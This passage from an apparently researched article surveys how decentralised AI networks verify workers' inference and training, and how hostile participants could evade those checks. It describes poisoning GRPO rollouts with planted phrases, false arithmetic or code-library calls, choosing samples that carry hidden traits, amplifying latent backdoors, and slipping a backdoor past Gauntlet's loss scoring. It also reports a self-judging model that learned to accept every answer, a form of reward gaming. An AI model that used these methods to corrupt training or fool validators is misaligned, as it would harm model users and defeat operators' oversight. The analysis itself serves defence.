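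The size of the margins adds further information. Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty set-up looks worse than a randomly chosen honest batch. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
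|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit model weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The method detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, fewer than in a typical reasoning answer. It also detects a compressed KV cache, which Ong and colleagues did not test in TOPLOC. Detecting the compressed cache takes thousands of tokens, so a validator would often have to combine several answers and could then judge only the batch as a whole. A worker who compressed the cache for only one answer in ten would be much harder to catch.

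The figure of 0.999 also averages over all alarm settings, including ones that would fail many honest workers. If the validator may fail no more than 1% of honest batches, the score for 4-bit weights drops to 0.977 at 300 tokens and doesn't reach 1.000 until 1,000 tokens. A network that takes stakes needs the stricter figure because it must keep false alarms rare.

Averages can also hide rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and chose at random between the top two candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin didn't reveal the bug, but counting only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The same approach should help with planted text. An honest answer normally contains about one token in thousands that the right model would have discarded, so ten in a row would stand out, even though they would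 barely change the average of a long answer.

### When the GPUs or software differ

A temperature of 1.1 was hard to detect in the table because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the A100 and the H200, and differences between these GPUs widened the range of margins the validator had to accept. When the worker and the validator used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and serving program, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this small change. For the two smaller models, mixing GPU types made almost no difference.

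Changing the software caused a larger problem. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly in a different program, from Hugging Face, the average margin was 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 they measured for 4-bit weights in vLLM. They judged the difference too large to count as rounding and left those runs out of their main results for this model.

This decision is reasonable for a customer who wants a particular implementation, but the 0.999 then doesn't apply to honest workers running arbitrary software. To detect quantisation reliably, an open network would have to prescribe the serving program for such models and measure how honest machines behave. Token-DiFR still allows far more variation than a check that requires byte-for-byte repetition.

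### Random projections instead of the largest values

A validator learns little from each token, because a match doesn't show how close the scores were. Small differences are directly visible in hidden states, so Karvonen and colleagues propose a second method, Activation-DiFR, which uses them to check the model's computation with very few tokens.

TOPLOC and grail keep only the largest values in the hidden state, while Activation-DiFR combines all the values. The worker and the validator generate the same table of random weights from a shared seed, and each number in the fingerprint is a weighted sum of the whole hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers might be reduced to a fingerprint of 8. The validator computes the same sums and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so hidden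 states that differ a lot are likely to have fingerprints that differ a lot.

Two tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999. Karvonen and colleagues also compared how much data each fingerprint needs to detect an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of at least 0.999, while failing fewer than 1% of honest batches:

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
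|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, worker on A100 and validator on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a network of mixed hardware. There, TOPLOC needed a fingerprint four times its standard size. The comparison favours TOPLOC in one respect, by using limits fitted to each model instead of TOPLOC's single set for all models.

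Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR accepts any text that has been through the right model, even if the tokens weren't sampled from it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it together with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high. Activation-DiFR lets workers sample however they like, but they have to modify their software to save the fingerprints.

### LOGIC and other checks without seeds

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method from Inference.net, which runs an open network of up to 10,000 GPUs. For each token, the worker returns the model's most likely candidates and their log probabilities. With 20 candidates, this takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression. Most serving programs can already supply these numbers, so the worker doesn't need to modify anything.

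The validator picks ten positions in the answer at random and computes its own list of candidate tokens at each. It keeps the candidates that are also on the worker's list, then pools the worker's numbers for them into one collection and its own into another. It compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions and converts it into a value between 0 and 1. The validator accepts the worker if the value is at least 0.95.

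In tests with Llama 3.2 3B, honest workers on an H100 and an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999. A worker running the 1-billion-parameter version scored about 0.006, and one using 8-bit weights scored about 0.150. Singh reports that the scores completely separated honest workers from dishonest ones.

The test's value measures how similar the worker's numbers are to the validator's, and the network has to set the threshold by experiment. A threshold of 0.95 doesn't imply a 5% chance of error. In the test's textbook use, two independent samples from the same distribution give a value below 0.95 in about 95% of cases. Honest workers pass here because their numbers aren't independent of the validator's. Both compute the same quantities at the same positions, so the two sets of numbers are almost identical.

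Singh presents LOGIC as a defence against workers who do the prefill with the right model and generate with a cheaper one. LOGIC catches these workers if they report the cheaper model's probabilities, but they can instead run the finished text through the right model and report its probabilities. Their report would then match, because LOGIC compares the lists of candidate tokens and doesn't check which one the worker chose. Rinberg and colleagues therefore group LOGIC with TOPLOC, as a check on whether a text is consistent with a model. Singh is also mistaken in criticising TOPLOC for covering only the prefill of the prompt, since TOPLOC makes a fingerprint for every 32 tokens of the answer.

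A validator can compute the probabilities of the chosen tokens itself, as grail does, instead of relying on the worker's report. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple version called cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of each token's probability. It needs no seed, but it took about 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as quantisation.

The cross-entropy test was also easy to deceive. A 4-bit model tends to choose tokens that the right model finds slightly less likely. A dishonest worker can compensate by lowering the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature until the average cross-entropy matched an honest worker's, the test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because its tokens didn't match those the right model would sample with the same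 seed. grail's percentile tests might be vulnerable to the same trick, since a lower temperature would also raise the 10th percentile.

### How much freedom a seed leaves

Rinberg and colleagues measured the remaining freedom because they wanted to stop an intruder who controls a company's server from smuggling out the model's weights by hiding data in the choice of output tokens. The intruder can hide one bit at a position where the validator accepts two tokens, and nothing where it accepts only one.

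With seeded checks on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel's full capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. In an open network, the same limit would let a worker choose freely between two tokens about once every ten tokens. The options at each choice are nearly tied, so the worker can't insert its own text, but it could consistently favour words that lead to a shorter answer.

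That measurement used ordinary prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that an attacker who controls the prompts can weaken the protection. Across six models, the slowdown fell from 146–254 times to 60–118 times. This is a realistic threat in a permissionless network, because a worker can also pose as a customer. Kezins concludes that validators should adjust their tolerance at each position to how uncertain the model is there.

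### What seeds require of workers

The worker must use a known sampling procedure and accept a seed for each request. vLLM already allows this, and its sampling code is only a few dozen lines long, so a validator can copy it. Other programs sample differently. Hugging Face's, for example, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and takes the token at a random point on that line. Karvonen and colleagues also provide a version of the check for this method, but would prefer providers to agree on one standard.

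Someone other than the worker has to set the seed. A worker that could choose the seed could try many and submit whichever answer suited it, and every token would still pass the check. In reinforcement learning, it could keep only the answers that earned a high reward, so the trainer would overestimate how often the model succeeds. Each answer in a GRPO group also needs its own seed, or the group would contain copies of the same answer.

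Speculative decoding is harder to accommodate. In this common technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass, which often makes generation two to three times as fast. The standard version accepts or replaces the proposed tokens at random, by a rule that preserves the large model's probabilities and therefore the quality of the output. But the random draws differ from those in ordinary sampling, so an honest worker using it would fail a check that expects one Gumbel draw per token.

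Karvonen and colleagues outline a solution in which the worker records, for each token, whether the large model accepted the draft model's proposal, replaced it, or added a token of its own after accepting all the proposals. The validator then replays the text through both models and applies the matching rule to each token. They haven't tested this, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own rules.

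Templar Research lists speculative decoding among the attacks that grail hadn't ruled out. A dishonest worker could accept too many of the draft model's tokens, for example by keeping every token to which the large model gives a probability of at least 10%. Few tokens would then look improbable, so the percentile tests might not detect the cheating. A seeded check would detect it, because sampling with the seed often gives a different token.

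A worker could also use a draft model honestly and still pass the seeded check. The worker would add the same noise to both models' scores and keep the draft's tokens before the first one that differs from the large model's choice. Apart from rounding differences, the text would match what the large model would have written alone, so the worker would save time without giving the customer a worse result.

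## Rollouts made to poison the trained model

A saboteur can write a correct solution and add something that the trained model will later repeat. A sampling check can show that a worker drew an answer from the right model, and a reward rule can show that the answer is correct, but neither shows that the answer is safe to train on.

GRPO offers few opportunities to poison the model when one trusted operator runs the training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls it "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data, because the model writes its own answers and a fixed rule scores them. The paper notes that this changes when the answers come from strangers' machines, since those strangers can submit any text they like.

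### One score for every token

The reward rule usually checks only a small part of an answer. In Blagoev and colleagues' maths experiments, it checked only whether the correct result appeared between two tags. GRPO then applies a single advantage to every token in the answer. If a solution opens with a slogan and earns an advantage of +1.73, GRPO reinforces the slogan as strongly as the working.

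When the reward doesn't identify which tokens earned it, training reinforces every token in a correct answer, including useless phrases. In ordinary training this does little harm, because a useless phrase that turns up by chance appears in wrong answers as well as right ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. If a saboteur puts the phrase only in correct answers, there are no decreases to offset the increases, and the model becomes more likely to produce it.

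### Tests with one hostile participant in four

Blagoev and colleagues, at Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel, tested this in November 2025. Four participants, one of them hostile, each trained a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and shared their answers with the others. Each round covered 32 prompts with 12 answers per prompt, and each experiment ran five times with different random seeds.

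The participants divided the work in one of two ways. When they split the prompts, each chose its own problems and wrote all 12 answers to them. When they split the answers, each wrote 3 of the 12 answers to every problem.

| Aim of the attack | Division of work | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a planted phrase | Split answers | Nearly 100% of answers, within 40 rounds |
| Calculate that 2 and 2 make 5 | Split prompts | About 90% success |
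| Load an unneeded code library | Split answers | Over 50% success |
| Write longer answers | Split prompts | Length more than doubled |

The library did only basic arithmetic, but its owner could add something harmful after people had started using the model.

The false sum was the hardest of these attacks to notice afterwards. Accuracy fell sharply on problems that involve 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 but not significantly on others, so a general benchmark would probably not show the drop. By contrast, the honest models' rewards fell noticeably during the code attack. The false sum also depended on the attacker choosing its own problems, because few problems in the dataset contain that calculation. Fixed task assignment, as in INTELLECT-2, would have made this attack much harder. The other attacks worked with either way of dividing the work.

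Models with 3 billion parameters were vulnerable too. The attack success rate passed 50% within 20 rounds, although most attacks took effect later than in the smaller models. Even these models are less than a tenth the size of INTELLECT-2, so the success rates may not apply to a run of that scale.

### How few answers it takes

A minority can have so much influence because of how the advantage is calculated. Suppose every honest answer to a hard problem is wrong, and a share p of the group's answers are poisoned but correct. Each poisoned answer then gets an advantage of √((1 − p) ÷ p). Their combined influence is p times this, or √(p(1 − p)).

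| Poisoned answers out of 12 | Advantage of each | Combined pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Splitting each prompt among more workers therefore gives less protection than one might expect. A saboteur who supplies one of a prompt's 12 answers has more than half the influence of one who supplies six of them.

Poisoned answers have less effect on training as the honest models improve. With three poisoned answers in the group, the advantage of each falls from 1.73 to 0.58 if six honest answers are also correct, and to zero if all nine are. The correct honest answers get the same advantage and train the model towards text without the poison. Blagoev and colleagues say this is why the attacks took longer on the larger models. It suggests that a network is most vulnerable early in training and on problems its model can rarely solve.

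### Looking for tokens the model wouldn't choose

Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences, one of which is a check on token probabilities. Each participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether the sampling rule could have picked each token. They reported that this caught every answer with the planted phrase but only 21.5% of those with the false sum, because a small model gives 5 enough probability after "2 + 2 =" to keep it among the candidates.

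The check takes little compute because it needs only one prefill pass, but everyone has to share the same model. If the sender's model has different weights, an honest answer may contain tokens that the receiver's model would never choose. The receiver would then need a current copy of every other participant's model to judge their answers fairly.

Rounding is another difficulty on mixed hardware. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest token in 2,500 from Llama 3.1 8B fell outside the list of candidates. At that rate, a rule that rejects an answer for a single such token would reject 11% of honest answers of 300 tokens and 86% of those with 5,000. A network that trains on long reasoning therefore has to tolerate a few improbable tokens, which leaves room for a short insertion. grail tests the opening tokens separately and bans only workers who fail repeatedly, which is a compromise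 between rejecting honest answers and missing insertions.

The check may also get weaker during an attack. Each false sum that gets through makes 5 a little more probable after "2 + 2 =", so later false sums are less unusual under the updated model. Once the model has fully learned the error, honest workers will produce it too.

### Asking another model for a verdict

The other defence uses Llama 3.1 8B as a judge and doesn't depend on a shared model. The judge writes a criticism of each answer, then accepts or rejects it. Rejected answers get zero reward. The judge stopped 91.7% of the answers with the planted phrase and 95.2% of those with the false sum.

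It accepted only 74.75% of honest answers, though, and Blagoev and colleagues found that it slowed learning. Falsely rejecting a correct answer does more harm than discarding it, because the answer gets a reward of zero. If another answer in its group succeeds, the rejected answer gets a negative advantage, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

The judge also takes a lot of compute. It was more than five times the size of the models in training and had to write a criticism of every answer, whereas the probability check needs only a single pass. The judge must already be good at the task, which is a problem for anyone trying to train a model to surpass the best available judge. Gensyn at first said it hadn't got the judge to work on code. A later version of the paper includes a judging prompt for code and reports that the defences stop every attack except the long answers.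 Blagoev and colleagues didn't test answers written to deceive the judge.

One experiment used the model in training as its own judge, which would have avoided the need for a better model, but it ended up accepting everything. Training rewarded it for correct solutions but never for correct verdicts, and accepting high-scoring answers raised its reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model didn't help much, and it slowed normal learning. Older defences from shared training look for outliers among numerical updates, but the participants here exchange only text.

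### Long answers that the model really wrote

The attack on answer length got past both defences. The hostile participant sampled the current model 80 times per question and submitted the longest of the highest-scoring answers. The token probabilities were normal because the current model had written every token. The reasoning in the answers was correct and relevant, so the judge accepted them.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task, but this would also cut off honest answers that need to be longer. INTELLECT-2's length penalty is a gentler alternative. It would give a correct answer closer to the requested length a higher reward than an overlong one in the same group. The penalty only works if somebody other than the worker calculates the reward.

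grail has a partial defence of this kind, though Templar Research introduced it to make training more efficient. The network produces three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use, and the trainer ranks the groups partly by reward per token. Groups full of long answers therefore tend to lose out. However, grail also gives every token equal weight in the update, whereas standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A 400-token answer that survives the ranking has four times the total weight of a 100-token one.

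These remedies depend on length being easy to measure. A worker could select for something harder to measure, such as flattery or a preference for one company's products. If 1% of the model's answers have the trait, a worker that draws 80 answers to a problem has a 55% chance of finding at least one with it. The worker could then submit such an answer for more than half of its problems, and every submitted answer would be a genuine sample.

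INTELLECT-2 fixed the problems each worker had to solve, but none of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list fixed the sampling seed. A worker could therefore answer the same problem repeatedly and submit the version it preferred. That answer would pass both fingerprint and probability checks.

### What a fixed seed would add

If the network sets both the problem and the seed for each answer, the worker has only one correct answer to submit. Blagoev and colleagues argue that validators could reject any altered answer if the seed were public, the models identical and the arithmetic reproducible bit for bit. They propose this as a remedy for the false sum but didn't build or test it. The same reasoning applies to the long answers, because a sample drawn with another seed isn't the one the network asked for.

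Karvonen and colleagues' seeded check supports this indirectly, because it detected answers that the right model generated with the wrong seed. They didn't test a worker that deliberately chose among samples.

A single altered token would be harder to catch. If the model gives 5 a probability of 2% after "2 + 2 =", a probability check would accept 5 every time, although sampling with the seed would produce it only one time in fifty. A validator that tolerates rounding would have to look for extreme margins to notice one wrong digit in a 300-token answer, whereas repeating the computation exactly would reveal the change immediately.

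A fixed seed would still let a worker withhold answers, in addition to the small freedom at near ties that Rinberg and colleagues measured. The worker could generate the required answer, decide that it lacks the trait and claim that its machine crashed. The effect depends on how many missing answers the network tolerates. If 1% of answers have the trait and a worker may skip 10% of its assignments, it can raise the trait's share of its submitted answers only to 1.1%. To reach 50%, it would have to skip 98 of every 100 assignments. Networks that let people join and leave freely would need to limit skipped assignments or give the abandoned problem and seed to another worker.

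### Traits that leave no mark in the text

Blagoev and colleagues plan to test subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that contains no visible trace of it. In the original experiments, models trained on number sequences from a teacher model acquired the teacher's preferences. Blagoev and colleagues think such an attack would be "virtually impossible to defend against".

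That may be too pessimistic for a network with fixed seeds. If another model wrote the text, or the right model wrote it under a hidden prompt, the tokens should not match. The saboteur would then have to choose among genuine samples, and there is some evidence that this alone can pass on a trait.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train two small models on invented words or numbers that the models had generated themselves. The only outside influence was a judge that preferred a particular animal and scored the answers in groups of eight. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the trained model's preferences moved towards the judge's animal. Replacing the scores with simple rankings made no detectable difference in the two set-ups where they tried it.

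The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. The animals the model named changed in only two set-ups. No set-up met the same standard of evidence when the judge came from a different model family. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers shifted some models, but not always towards the kind of answer the judge favoured.

A worker that chooses which samples to submit has similar influence, but only over its own share of the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) comes closer to this case because it selects from existing data, taking 25,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a pool of 740,000. Training on these pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. This kind of selection also affected models other than the one used to choose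 the data. But keeping only 3.4% of the pool is very selective, and the training method wasn't GRPO.

The same paper offers a possible defence, a method that uses the data to infer a prompt describing the hidden trait. A network could try this on each worker's accepted rollouts. Researchers still dispute how widely subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

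### Poison that honest workers pass on

Checks on workers can't help if the poison is already in the model or the training problems. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted a tendency to call an outside service in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 before reinforcement learning. The models initially did this at a rate of only 0% to 0.2%. Answers that called the service earned higher rewards, and ordinary GRPO raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other kinds. Every worker in such a run could follow its instructions exactly and still help spread the behaviour.

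*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the training problems. It needed only about 200 poisoned examples and had almost no effect on training performance. If a fixed formula assigned the problems, honest workers would end up answering the poisoned ones. A network that starts from someone else's open-weight model or dataset therefore has to examine that model or dataset before dealing with seeds.

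Later safety training may not remove the damage. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through a participant that handled one part of a divided model, and it still worked in 60% of cases after safety training. That attack didn't use rollouts, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long the effects of poisoned rollouts would last.

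### When every participant trains a different model

Some networks have no common model to check rollouts against. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gensyn system in which participants train whatever models they like and share the models' answers as plain text. A participant that uses another's answer trains on it as if its own model had written it, however unlikely that model would have been to do so.

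In a controlled test with eight models of 0.5 billion parameters, training on an equal mix of their own answers and shared ones raised the total reward by 94%. The models also learned the required answer format almost immediately, without a separate reward for it. An unwanted habit could spread in the same way, as the planted phrase did in Blagoev and colleagues' tests.

In a public trial with thousands of machines, participants picked outside answers at random and didn't filter them. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models learned faster with these answers than without them, but the stronger 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did about equally well either way. The owners of the stronger models therefore accepted strangers' text for little or no measurable benefit.

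Proof of honest sampling would offer little protection against poisoned rollouts, because a participant could train its own model to have the unwanted trait and then prove that an answer came from that model. Recalculating rewards offers only partial protection, because the sender supplies the question, the answer and the answer key. Unless the receiver works out the solution independently, a wrong answer that matches a false key would get full marks.

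The remaining options are a judging model, a preference for senders with a good record, or a limit on how much outside text each participant uses. Amico and colleagues leave filtering and the balance between local and outside answers in untrusted networks to future work. A lower limit would reduce the amount of poisoned text used in training, but also some of the benefit. When outside answers made up a quarter of the training data instead of half, the gain in total reward fell from 94% to 52%.

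## How Covenant-72B scored updates from open participants

In pre-training, workers submit changes to the model's weights, so a validator has no sampled tokens to check. Repeating the training takes about as much computation as the original. In the Covenant-72B run, each worker trained for 20 minutes per round on at least eight B200 GPUs, so repeating the training for every submission would have required a second network as large as the first.

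Repeating a random sample of the work would take less computation, but results from honest participants on different machines wouldn't match exactly. Verde's dispute search could trace a mismatch to one operation, but the library that makes its results reproducible only handles programs that fit on one GPU. Covenant-72B's weights take up 291 GB at 32-bit precision, more than a B200 GPU can hold.

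Covenant AI, the company behind the run, therefore measured whether an update improved the model instead of checking how the worker had computed it.

### From approved to open participation

Earlier large runs admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Psyche Consilience, from Nous Research, trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues say that such projects chose vetted contributors and hadn't fully solved the incentive and quality control problems of an open network. Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute computing power to INTELLECT-1 through its platform, but people couldn't connect their machines without approval.

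The same 2025 paper introduced Gauntlet, the scoring system later used for Covenant-72B, and reported a test of it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and the network averaged the 15 best-rated workers' updates in each of 20,000 rounds. The model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three benchmarks.

Covenant-72B was about 60 times larger. Training began on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, and the final report was published in March 2026. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and the network used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20.

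Lidin and colleagues used blockchain IDs to count at least 70 different participants in the run. They call this a lower bound because an ID can change hands, but one owner can also hold several IDs, so the number of people could be smaller.

### What a worker submits

Every worker starts a round with the same weights and, after 30 steps, computes

pseudo-gradient = weights at the start − weights after 30 steps

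The network then applies the average of the selected pseudo-gradients:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average pseudo-gradient

The learning rate was 1 for most of the run. Without compression, this would amount to averaging the workers' trained models.

The compression method, SparseLoCo, reduces each worker's upload from 291 GB to about 2 GB per round. It divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 with the largest absolute values in each. It stores each of those as a 2-bit approximate value and a 12-bit position, which shrinks a chunk from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

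The numbers a worker doesn't send go into an error-feedback buffer, and 95% of their value carries over to the next round. Suppose three weights change by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the worker can send only one number. It sends 0.9 and keeps 0.4 and 0.1 in the buffer. If the next round's changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, adding 95% of the buffer gives 0.3, 0.58 and 0.195. The worker now sends 0.58 for the second weight, although the first weight changed more in that round.

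Replay is harder still because each submission depends on a buffer built up on the worker's machine over earlier rounds, as the algorithm in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) shows. A validator would need a copy of this buffer, and would have to either trust the copy or repeat the earlier rounds too.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

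Workers upload their updates to cloud storage and publish the access keys on the Bittensor blockchain. The storage service records when each file arrived. Other workers can read the files, which makes copying easy.

The validator first runs fast checks on a large share of the workers to confirm that each update arrived in the right time window and has the right format, and that the worker's copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 version, workers also sent two numbers from each block of weights, which the validator used to estimate how many updates a worker had missed. Missing more than three counted as a failure. Each failure multiplied part of the worker's score by 0.75, so eight in a row would cut the score to a tenth.

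Each participant's model has to match the validator's because Gauntlet scores an update by its effect on the validator's copy. An early version let the copies drift apart, so the validator couldn't distinguish a bad update from a good one computed from different weights.

For a small random sample of workers, the validator measures the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. It does this before and after applying the update:

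LossScore = loss before the update − loss after the update

A positive score means the update helped. In the 2025 version, the validator applied only a reduced step, because one worker's update is noisier than the average of many and a full step can raise the loss even when the direction is good.

Measuring an update's effect on the loss takes far less computation than replaying the worker's training. A worker processes about 11.8 million tokens per round, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as measuring the loss on it. If the validator used batches of 100 sequences, measuring the loss on two batches before and after the update would take about 2% of the worker's computation.

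The validator uses the second batch to detect copied updates. Each worker must train on assigned data, and the validator compares the update's LossScore on some of that data with its score on random data. A model usually improves most on text it has just seen, so an honest worker's update should do better on the assigned batch. A copied update has no such advantage on the data assigned to the copier. The validator records +1 or −1 and keeps a running average, called the data mark in the example below.

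Because LossScores vary so much from one round to the next, the validator ranks the workers it has tested in a round instead of averaging their scores. It uses the ranking to update each worker's skill rating with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in games with many competitors. A worker's final score is the skill rating times the data mark. The network averages the updates of the top-scoring workers, and pays workers in proportion to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. Like grail's fourth-power rule, the squaring discourages people from splitting one operation among several workers.

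Before averaging, the network also rescales updates relative to their median norm, so that a single enormous update doesn't dominate the average. The norm measures how large an update's values are overall.

Bittensor combines payment scores from several validators, each of which puts up a stake. In the 2025 design, however, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of selected workers and the official copy of the model. That validator sometimes ran out of memory during the 72-billion-parameter run, and workers then fell out of sync with the shared model.

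### One round with three workers

In this invented example, A trains honestly, B copies A's update, and C multiplies its update by 100. A and C have each passed ten earlier tests, while B has copied from the start. All three start the round with a skill rating of 30. The data mark keeps 90% of its old value after each test, so ten passes have raised it to 0.65 for A and C. B's mixed results have left its mark near 0.

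| Worker | LossScore, random data | LossScore, assigned data | New data mark | New skill rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.69 | 31 | 21 |
| B, copies A | 0.010 | 0.009 | −0.10 | 31 | −3 |
| C, oversized | −0.800 | −0.810 | 0.49 | 28 | 14 |

B's update is as good as A's on random data, so only the data mark distinguishes them. B might have scored 0.011 on its assigned data by luck and passed, so the validator needs many tests to recognise a copier. If it tested five workers per round, as in the 2025 run, each of 24 workers would wait an average of an hour and 45 minutes between tests, and ten tests would take about 17 hours.

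C's update is very harmful, but its good record still gives it the second-highest score. If the network selects two workers, it selects A and C, and C loses its place only after further bad results. Suppose A's and B's updates have a norm of 1 and C's has a norm of 100. Without rescaling, C would account for 99% of the sum of the two selected updates' norms. If the network scales every update to the median norm of 1, C accounts for half, and with 17 selected workers it would account for 6%.

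The rescaling mattered even more in the 2025 version, because the validator kept only the sign of each number when it tested an update. Multiplying an honest update by 100 wouldn't have changed its LossScore.

### What a good score leaves open

A good score shows that an update reduced the loss on the text the validator sampled, but not who computed the update or how much work went into it. A worker could copy another's update and add a little training on its own assigned data. Because the data test records only which score is higher, a small advantage on that data would be enough to pass.

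The score does not show what other data a worker used, and Gauntlet allows extra data. Covenant AI could therefore only estimate the number of training tokens. It calculated the figure of 1.1 trillion from the number of workers, the recommended batch size and the number of steps, with a correction for failed uploads.

A saboteur could exploit this freedom by training on its assigned text and also on documents in which a rare phrase is always followed by false information. If the phrase doesn't appear in the validator's sample, the loss on that sample falls as it would for an honest update. The network would then average the update into the model, including the hidden association, and pay the saboteur for it.

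How well this would work at Covenant-72B's scale is unknown. Each selected worker had only about a seventeenth of the influence in a round, and honest updates might weaken the association. But a Covenant-72B worker had the whole model and the training text, which is more access than the attacker that Ersoy and colleagues studied had. That attacker held only some of the model's middle layers and couldn't read the training text, so it prepared a backdoored model in advance and introduced the backdoor gradually.

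### Tests against hostile workers

In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues simulated three workers: one with the standard amount of data, one with twice as much, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings quickly separated them, which supports using Gauntlet to reward effort and detect faults. However, the paper contains no experiment with a deliberately hostile worker, which might try to look normal, unlike one that falls behind by accident.

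They also write that giving every update equal length greatly reduced the harm from faulty or hostile workers in the live run, but give no measurements. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious workers.

The Covenant-72B report adds no attack tests. The network left out an average of 7.5 submissions per round, and Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons. They don't say how many submissions were left out for each reason, so readers can't tell from the average how common cheating was.

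*SENTINEL* (2026) describes a validator for networks that divide a model's layers among workers. The validator keeps running averages of the activations and gradients passing between groups of layers and looks for workers that deviate from them. In tests of more than 75 attack set-ups, it usually detected strong attacks but sometimes missed weak ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was consistently above 90%. But the attacks were meant to disrupt training, and the ones that raised the loss most were the easiest to detect, whereas a backdoor is designed to leave the loss almost unchanged.

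*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open network on Bittensor that divides a model this way. It flags workers that repeatedly take part in computations with a high loss. The evidence comes from a toy simulation with five layers and five workers per layer, and the method assumes that workers in different layers don't coordinate.

Covenant AI's next project after the 72-billion-parameter run was Crusades, a contest that rewarded miners for optimisation work. Participants "broke" the first version within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, and the company had to start again with a new one. Crusades didn't use Gauntlet to average updates, but it gave a more realistic idea of how quickly open participants will look for loopholes when there is money to earn.

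### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two conventionally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (trained on 2 trillion tokens).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
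| PIQA | Everyday physics | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying science facts | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible ending | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two, though it was trained on less text than either. A short final phase of training on higher-quality data, including instructions, code and maths, raised its MMLU score from 62.5 and gave it the lead on that benchmark. The models used different data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open participation.

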